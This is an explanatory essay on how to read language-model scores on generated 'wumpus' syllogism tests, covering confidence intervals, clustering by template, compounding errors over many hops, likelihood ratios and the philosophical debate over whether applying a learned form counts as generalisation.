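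Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 newly generated wumpus questions right. Another 100 questions from the same generator would probably give a slightly different score, so 98% is only an estimate of the model's true accuracy over all the questions the generator could produce. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the test results by a method that accounts for this variation. If researchers repeated the test many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true accuracy.

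For an observed accuracy p on n questions, the usual interval is:

> p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here that gives 95.3% to 100.7%, although no model can get more than 100% right. A perfect score is even worse, because the interval then has no width at all, as if 100 right answers proved that the model never makes a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe both faults. In their simulations of 100-question tests, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains every accuracy θ that satisfies:

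> |p − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

The only difference is that the square root uses the candidate accuracy θ instead of the observed one. For 98 out of 100, the Wilson interval is 93.0% to 99.4%. The model's error rate may therefore be anywhere from about one question in 14 to fewer than one in 150.

A model with a perfect score may still make errors. One that gets 3% of questions wrong will answer 100 in a row correctly with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, about 4.8%. So a score of 100 out of 100 is hard to reconcile with an error rate much above 3%, but is consistent with one of 2%. More generally, something that never happens in n tries could still have a true rate as high as 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The Wilson interval is slightly wider and allows an error rate of up to 3.7% here.

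By the rule of three, the four models that scored 100% on Canoğlu and Qara's 200 five-hop items could still have an error rate as high as 1.5%. The fifth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 98% when asked to reason first, missing four items that each of the others got right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question. If two models were equally reliable, four disagreements between them would all go against the same model one time in eight by chance. The two-point difference is therefore weak evidence that Gemini is worse under that prompt.

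Published scores usually come without such an interval. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for computing these intervals, adds that a model's answers vary from run to run, so the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### Four hundred items from four templates

The intervals above assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence, but generated questions often aren't. Suppose a program made a 400-question test from four templates, each a fixed form and sentence pattern with slots for the names. If a model gets one question from a template right, it will probably get the others right too, so the hundredth question from that template adds little evidence beyond the first few.

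Statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping reduces the effective number of observations:

> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
>
> effective number of items = total items / design effect

Here m is the number of items per template, and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same template. If ρ is 0, those results are no more alike than results on items from different templates. If ρ is 1, the model gets all of a template's items right or all of them wrong.

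The formula is common in teaching experiments, because students in the same class tend to get similar results. *The instructional modality used for contextual vertical integration of anatomy* describes a trial planned for about 396 students in 33 tutorial groups. With 12 students per group and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect was 1.55, so the 396 students counted as about 255 independent students.

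If ρ is 0.3 for the 400 creature items, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. Dividing 400 by 30.7 gives about 13, so the test carries roughly as much information as 13 independent items. A score of 98% has a Wilson interval of 96.1% to 99.0% with 400 independent items, but about 74% to 99.9% with 13. The wider interval is itself rough, because Bowyer and colleagues found that standard corrections for grouping also work badly on small samples.

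Generating more items from the same four templates adds little information. Even ten thousand would carry only as much information as about 13 independent items, because the effective number can never exceed the number of templates divided by ρ. Medical trials limited to a few clinics have the same problem, and *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* notes that adding patients at the same clinics improves precision little. Spreading the 400 creature items over 40 templates would raise the effective number to about 108.

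A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for tests of language models, though it is well above the 0.05 from the anatomy trial. Miller gives figures for MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the grouping made the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, 1.88 times as large. The design effect is the square of that number, about 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. A maths problem in ten languages is also a fair analogy for a wumpus puzzle with ten sets of names. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled.

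This penalty applies only if the four templates are meant to represent a wider range of problems. Someone who wants to know how accurate a model is on those four templates has 400 useful observations. A high score on PrOntoQA can therefore measure performance on PrOntoQA precisely but give much less evidence about chains of deduction in general.

### Small errors over many hops

Two models can also have nearly the same score on short proofs and very different scores on long ones. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, and mistakes are independent of each other, its chance of getting a whole proof right is:

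> accuracy over n hops = pⁿ

| Accuracy per hop | 5 hops | 20 hops | 64 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 53% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 99.92% | 99.6% | 98% | 95% |

The models in the top two rows differ by four percentage points at five hops and by 35 points at 64 hops. A test of 100 five-hop items could easily fail to show the difference, because the weaker model would get at least 98 of them right about one time in eight.

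A perfect score is also weak evidence of accuracy on long proofs. By the rule of three, a model that gets 200 out of 200 five-hop items right could still have an error rate of 1.5% per item, or about 0.3% per hop. At that rate, it would get only about 82% of 64-hop proofs right.

The formula could be wrong in either direction. A model that checks its work may catch a mistake several hops later, and would then get more long proofs right than the table shows. It would get fewer right if its error rate per hop rises as the text grows. At a constant 99% accuracy per hop, a model would get 80% of 22-step proofs right, but every model tested on ProloNg fell to chance level by that depth. The table also counts correct proofs, so scores on true-or-false answers would fall towards 50% instead of zero.

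### Comparing explanations

None of this arithmetic shows why a model answers correctly. For that, one has to compare how well different explanations predict the score. The likelihood ratio does this by dividing the probability of the evidence under one explanation by its probability under another. It then tells us how far to change our minds:

> odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

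At least three explanations could account for a near-ceiling score on wumpus puzzles. The model may be able to work out what follows from any rules the prompt states. It may have learned only one narrow form of argument, such as chains of "every A is a B", which it can apply to any nouns. Or it may only recall facts from its training data.

Suppose a model capable of general inference has a 0.95 probability of a near-ceiling score, at least 98 of 100 true-or-false questions correct, allowing for the occasional misreading. A model that only recalls facts would have to guess, and its chance of scoring that high by guessing is practically zero. A generous estimate of 0.02 allows for a leaked answer key or a shortcut that the test's controls missed. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, so someone who began with even odds between these two explanations should now be about 98% confident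 in general inference.

The comparison with a narrowly learned form comes out very differently. Such a model might stumble on an unusual sentence pattern, but it should usually do well, so suppose it gets a near-ceiling score with probability 0.80. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and even odds move only to about 54%. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the result is as follows:

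| Explanation | Probability of a near-ceiling score | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General inference | 0.95 | 33.3% | 53.7% |
| Narrowly learned form | 0.80 | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Recall of facts | 0.02 | 33.3% | 1.1% |

The score almost rules out recall, but it only slightly favours general inference over a narrow form of it. This helps to explain why people can keep disagreeing about the same score. Considering only those two explanations, a sceptic who starts at 10% for general inference should move to about 12%, and an enthusiast who starts at 90% should move to 91%.

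The 0.80 is open to dispute. If the test used sentence patterns that a narrow routine would probably fail on, 0.40 might be fairer, and even odds would rise to 70%. But more items of the same kind add little evidence, because a model that has learned the form will pass a thousand of them about as easily as a hundred.

Puzzles in which later facts overturn earlier conclusions could provide much stronger evidence. Suppose the same model would do well on them with probability 0.70 if it is capable of general inference but 0.10 if it has learned the narrow form. Passing would raise confidence in general inference from 54% to 89%, and failing would lower it to 28%. These puzzles are harder under both explanations, but more informative because the two probabilities are further apart.

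### Right every time

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them. Once a company's models did well on a benchmark, that company tended to use it less or drop it.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind tried another approach, using questions that people find easy but marking the answers more strictly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

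The ordinary measure is the share of correct answers on a single try. The stricter measure, which the paper calls family pass⁴, gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as 16 right answers out of 16.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, but when a family counted as solved only if the model succeeded every time, they averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every family at least once, so they didn't lack the ability. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

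The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single tries right. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have passed only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the families. It actually passed 92.4%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in a minority of families. Mistakes in long proofs may be similarly concentrated, in which case a model would get more proofs right than pⁿ predicts.

These figures don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models.

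The results don't transfer directly to wumpus puzzles either, because visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers and creature puzzles contain only text. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far more on text and symbols than on images. In the category closest to a wumpus puzzle, models must manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore their meaning, but this category has only eight families, too few to measure a small failure rate.

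The marking method would be easy to apply to fictional-creature tasks. A researcher could take the question about Max, write three variants with new names, a new property and a different order of premises, and ask all four versions four times each. Requiring all 16 answers to be right would expose a model that usually gets the question right but sometimes gets it wrong.

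## Is applying a learned form to a new creature already generalisation?

In the likelihood ratios, general inference and a narrowly learned form were rival explanations. Some philosophers and psychologists would reject this distinction. They would say that if a model can follow "every A is a B" whatever A and B are, it already has an abstract rule, and applying a rule to new cases is what generalising means. Others would reply that a model trained on thousands of examples of this form is only inserting new words into it. The two sides could agree about every score, so more wumpus questions won't settle the disagreement.

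### Any name will do

The classic argument for the first view is older than language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, start from how people know a language. A tourist can memorise one sentence from a phrase book without being able to say any other, but a native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Their explanation is that the two sentences are built from the same parts by the same rules, and they think the same is true of thoughts.

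Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the argument to inference. Anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q", because the same operation does both. A neural network of the 1980s could learn both inferences, but it could just as easily learn one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that nothing in the design of such networks makes them systematic, even if a particular network happens to be.

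By this standard, a model that can reason from "every wumpus is a yumpus" should also be able to reason from "every yumpus is a wumpus", and a near-ceiling score over randomly chosen names is good evidence that it can. GPT-4 failed this standard on the Alice puzzle, where swapping the numbers of brothers and sisters turned near-perfect accuracy into near-total failure. Fodor and Pylyshyn say minds don't have this kind of gap, although people do have some gaps, since their accuracy on syllogisms depends on the content. Failures on very long proofs don't violate the standard, because Fodor and Pylyshyn exempt inferences of the same type that differ in length. They explain in a footnote that a mind that could handle only the shorter one would be no surprise.

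*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same complaint about current AI systems, that their design mostly does not require systematicity and corrective techniques are added afterwards. This matters less for a test score than for a theory of the mind, because a model that became systematic through training still gives the right answers. But if the design doesn't guarantee systematicity, the model could still fail on kinds of cases nobody has tested.

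Marcus (1998) notes in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that people told that all gronks are bleems and all bleems are blickets can infer that all gronks are blickets. One explanation is that they use a rule with variables, placeholders like the A in "every A is a B". To test whether the simple networks of the time could learn such a rule, Marcus trained them to copy strings of ten binary digits. When every training string ended in 0, a network given ten ones copied the first nine and wrote 0 at the end.

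Another network learned sentences such as "a rose is a rose" but couldn't complete "a blicket is a …". It had a separate unit for each word, and training adjusted the connections to each unit independently, so training on 999 words would not have helped it with a thousandth.

Marcus also counts an item as new, or outside the training space, if any of its features did not occur in training. He calls generalisation to such items extrapolation, and generalisation within the training space interpolation. What counts as a feature depends on how the system encodes its input. A modern model encodes "wumpus" as fragments that occur often in its training data, so by this definition a wumpus puzzle probably requires only interpolation. Cacioli's models, by contrast, had never adjusted their numbers for "zull", and they failed on it much as Marcus would have predicted.

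So Marcus's work partly supports both sides. He treats the free use of new names as a sign of abstract rules, but by his definition most invented names fall inside a modern model's training space.

Marcus (2003) adds in *The Algebraic Mind* that the strongest evidence for rules over variables comes from tasks where each new input has its own new output, such as copying a name, because memorised answers can't help. True-or-false questions give weaker evidence because any number of names lead to the same two answers. A model that writes "Max is a yumpus" on the way to its answer has at least had to put the right new name in the right place.

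### Filling in a blank

The best-known statement of the second view is *On the Measure of Intelligence* by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019). It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard the generalisation was. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, explains that the definition has to include experience because developers with unlimited training data can give a system as much skill as they like. Two models might both score 100% on wumpus puzzles, one after 20 practice puzzles and the other after 20 million. On Chollet's definition, the first model is far more intelligent, other things being equal.

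ARC Prize also wants a system to handle problems that its developers didn't anticipate. Puzzles with new names from a public generator hardly qualify, since any developer who reads the code knows that the names will change.

The two sides use "generalisation" differently. *Continual-ARC* (2026) gives a system a long stream of ARC tasks, then stops it from learning and tests it on fresh instances of those tasks and on 100 tasks that the stream never included. *Continual-ARC* treats the first test as a measure of memorisation and only the second as a measure of generalisation. Engineers who split their data at random, however, use fresh instances of practised tasks to measure generalisation. If a model practised on wumpus puzzles and then solved a new one, they would therefore call the result generalisation, while *Continual-ARC* would class it as memorisation.

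Nwadike and colleagues use three categories instead of two: memorisation, comprehension and reasoning. Memorisation is reproducing text the model has seen. Comprehension relies on learned associations that survive rewording and small changes. For example, when asked where Sammy might go to be where the people are, a model can choose "populated areas" because the two phrases are closely associated. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps. On this account, enough practice on one form can turn a reasoning task into a comprehension task.

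Because a right answer can come from any of the three, Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to judge whether the written steps are valid (each follows from what came before) and faithful (they reflect how the model reached its answer). This would help expose shortcuts, but it can't distinguish a practised form from a new one, because practised steps can also be valid and faithful, like those of a bookkeeper who has done long division for thirty years.

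*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's standard may be too closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle, so that the tests measure a talent for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. Efficiency is also harder to measure than accuracy. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC tasks differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Accuracy alone can therefore miss large differences in efficiency, but the comparison is based on cost, and a system that is cheap to run may still have needed an enormous amount of training.

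### People learn forms too

Students learn to run a deduction backwards by practising on examples in logic class. If using a practised form doesn't count as reasoning, then a logician who solves the puzzle about Max isn't reasoning either, and most people would take that as a sign that the standard is wrong.

The best reply is that people need far less practice than models do. The preschoolers who began with merds did very well, though they had presumably never seen a syllogism about merds. Marcus and his colleagues found that even seven-month-old infants seem to extend simple language-like patterns to new words. Chollet's definition takes the amount of practice into account, so people can learn forms from examples and still rate well under it.

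The comparison isn't quite fair, because a four-year-old has heard "all" and "because" in everyday speech for years. Still, the difference in the amount of text is so large that the reply is convincing as a claim about learning, though less so as a claim about reasoning. The logician may follow the same steps as a first-year student who met the form last week, and it would be odd to say that only the student is reasoning. Chollet's standard is a good way to measure how well a system learns, but how a system learned a rule doesn't settle whether it is now following that rule.

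Which question matters depends on what one wants to predict. Evidence that a model can apply a practised form is enough for someone who needs it to apply known rules to new customers, but someone who expects the rules to change needs evidence that it can learn new ones.

### "Something like it was in the data"

A sceptic can explain away any success by saying that the training data contained something similar. For example, they can say that a model follows a chain of categories because it saw such chains in training, or handles exceptions because it saw textbooks about them. Used this way, the explanation predicts nothing, because no possible result could count against it. Enthusiasts can make the same mistake in reverse by calling any success generalisation, since every item is new in some respect.

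Sceptics can answer this by saying in advance which similarity matters. Marcus did so in a second experiment with binary digits. He first trained a network to copy strings with both 0 and 1 in every position, then trained it to reverse strings, using only strings that ended in 0. The network couldn't reverse strings that ended in 1. It had often copied such strings, but that was irrelevant because it had never been trained to reverse them. Marcus's account of the training space predicted this failure, and a success would have counted against it.

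Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, but they can make predictions before testing them. Suppose a sceptic had claimed in advance that models learn only chains of "every A is a B" and will fail when a later fact overturns a conclusion. The DERELAB results would have supported this for GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning, which seldom changed its answer after such facts. They would have counted against it for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, whose accuracy was almost the same whether a new fact supported or overturned its answer. The sceptic would then have to give up the claim about Qwen3-32B rather than say afterwards that it must have practised this form too.

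This makes the sceptic's claim testable, but it doesn't fully replace access to the training data. Qwen3-32B's training data may have included exceptions too, so its success shows only that it isn't limited to the one form the sceptic named.

### Seventeen habits or one rule

A single success usually fits several explanations, and researchers who study animals have dealt with this problem for more than a century. *Position*, a paper on what animal researchers can teach people who test language models, begins with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to tiny movements his owner made unknowingly.

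A later case is closer to the wumpus puzzles. Chimpanzees saw a sample and then had to pick the matching item from several choices. They got more than 90% right, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate habits, each for choosing in a particular situation, rather than the rule their score had suggested, "pick the one that matches".

New names on every item prevent a model from using one habit per name, but it could still use one habit per form, such as one for "every A is a B" and another for "no B is C". A test with only a few forms could not reveal these habits, just as the original test did not reveal the chimpanzees' habits.

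Animal researchers respond by running several experiments, each ruling out a different explanation. To test whether macaques can judge how many shapes are in a picture, Brannon and Terrace first had to stop them from judging by the total coloured area. Keeping that area constant made the shapes smaller as their number rose, so the monkeys could have used size instead. They ended up with seven sets of pictures. No single set was conclusive, but a monkey that succeeds on all seven either judges number or uses a different trick for each set, and the second explanation becomes less plausible with every set.

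A sceptic can always propose another trick that the experiments haven't ruled out. All experimental science has this limit, which is a reason to be modest about conclusions but doesn't make every explanation equally good.

*Position* also describes an experiment that complicates the case against practised forms. Pigeons learning a matching task memorised what to do when the set of pictures was small, such as 24, but switched to a general rule with larger sets of up to 768. Something similar may happen when a model trains on hundreds of thousands of wumpus puzzles, because memorising the names becomes useless and a rule that works for any name is easier to learn. But variety in the names gives the model no reason to learn a rule that also covers new forms.

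Sceptics sometimes appeal to Morgan's Canon, the principle that one shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one explains its behaviour. For language models, it is often unclear which explanation is lower. A single rule for following premises may be simpler than hundreds of habits for different sentence patterns, even though it sounds like the higher ability.

Animal researchers also use the word "functional" when a behaviour is clear but its cause isn't. For example, adult meerkats bring injured prey to young pups and do so less as the pups grow up. This looks like teaching, but nobody knows whether the adults have any idea of what the pups know, so researchers call it functional teaching. One could likewise say that a model with a near-ceiling score does functional deduction about invented creatures, which describes what it demonstrably does without claiming to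 explain how.

### A proof that nobody had written

Success on an unsolved mathematical problem is a very different kind of evidence. In 2009, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much the value changes when that bit flips:

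> influence of a bit = average of (change in value when the bit flips)²

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits:

> f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes f by only 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. The conjecture is that if a polynomial's value has variance v and its degree (the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term) is d, then some bit must have an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are.

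Such a polynomial can describe the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes". An ordinary computer can simulate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, then the next, until the remaining bits hardly matter. If there is always a fairly influential bit to read, this takes few reads, so a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

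The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, adds that human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it. He also mentions a 2019 attempt that turned out to be wrong.

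The model can't have recalled the proof, because no proof was known. Guessing wouldn't help either, because Lean checks every step. No test with two possible answers can rule out recall and luck nearly as convincingly.

But the methods were partly familiar. PSI credits ideas from several mathematicians, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August told PSI that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work". Someone could therefore say that the system only recombined what it had learned.

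Fodor and Pylyshyn mention the philosopher David Hume's view that people form the idea of a unicorn by joining the idea of a horse to the idea of a horn. They think mere association can't explain this ability to take ideas apart and recombine them, so on their view, calling something a recombination is not a criticism.

Other standards lead to different verdicts. By Nwadike and colleagues' definition, a three-day search for an unknown proof seems a clear case of reasoning. On Chollet's definition the proof is hard to score, because the model had presumably learned from a huge amount of mathematics. More data could have supplied much of the skill needed to find the proof, though not the proof itself. Applied literally, Marcus's definition of the training space makes any proof in standard notation interpolation, because all its symbols are familiar. That definition is too coarse for this dispute,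 because it puts a solution to a problem from 2009 in the same class as a question about Max.

The proof was new as a complete argument, but many of its ingredients already existed, as in most proofs by people. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found this one given some more years.

Some recent proofs look less like recombination. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain systems of equations are hard to solve even approximately. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) posted the summary of a talk on the proof by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She sees the main innovation as a new code, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test", so one of the proof's ingredients is itself new. But Hadamard codes and noise tests are both established tools, and a determined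 sceptic could call the new code a recombination too. Any proof could be described this way, however original it is, so the description can't be used to test whether a model has gone beyond its training distribution.

These proofs don't settle the argument about wumpuses because they measure something different. A system needs to find a proof only once and can fail many times first, whereas a creature test counts every mistake. PSI's result also came from a whole research system, and Aaronson doesn't know how much the software around the model contributed.

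The proofs are a reason to start with more confidence that some AI systems are capable of general inference, but they don't make the wumpus score more informative. A model that had learned the form only narrowly would be almost as likely to get that score as one capable of general inference.

Creature tests still have some value despite the proofs, because they measure how reliably a model handles new names and facts. But GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, got all 200 of its five-hop wumpus questions right, so even the model that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture could not have scored higher on them.
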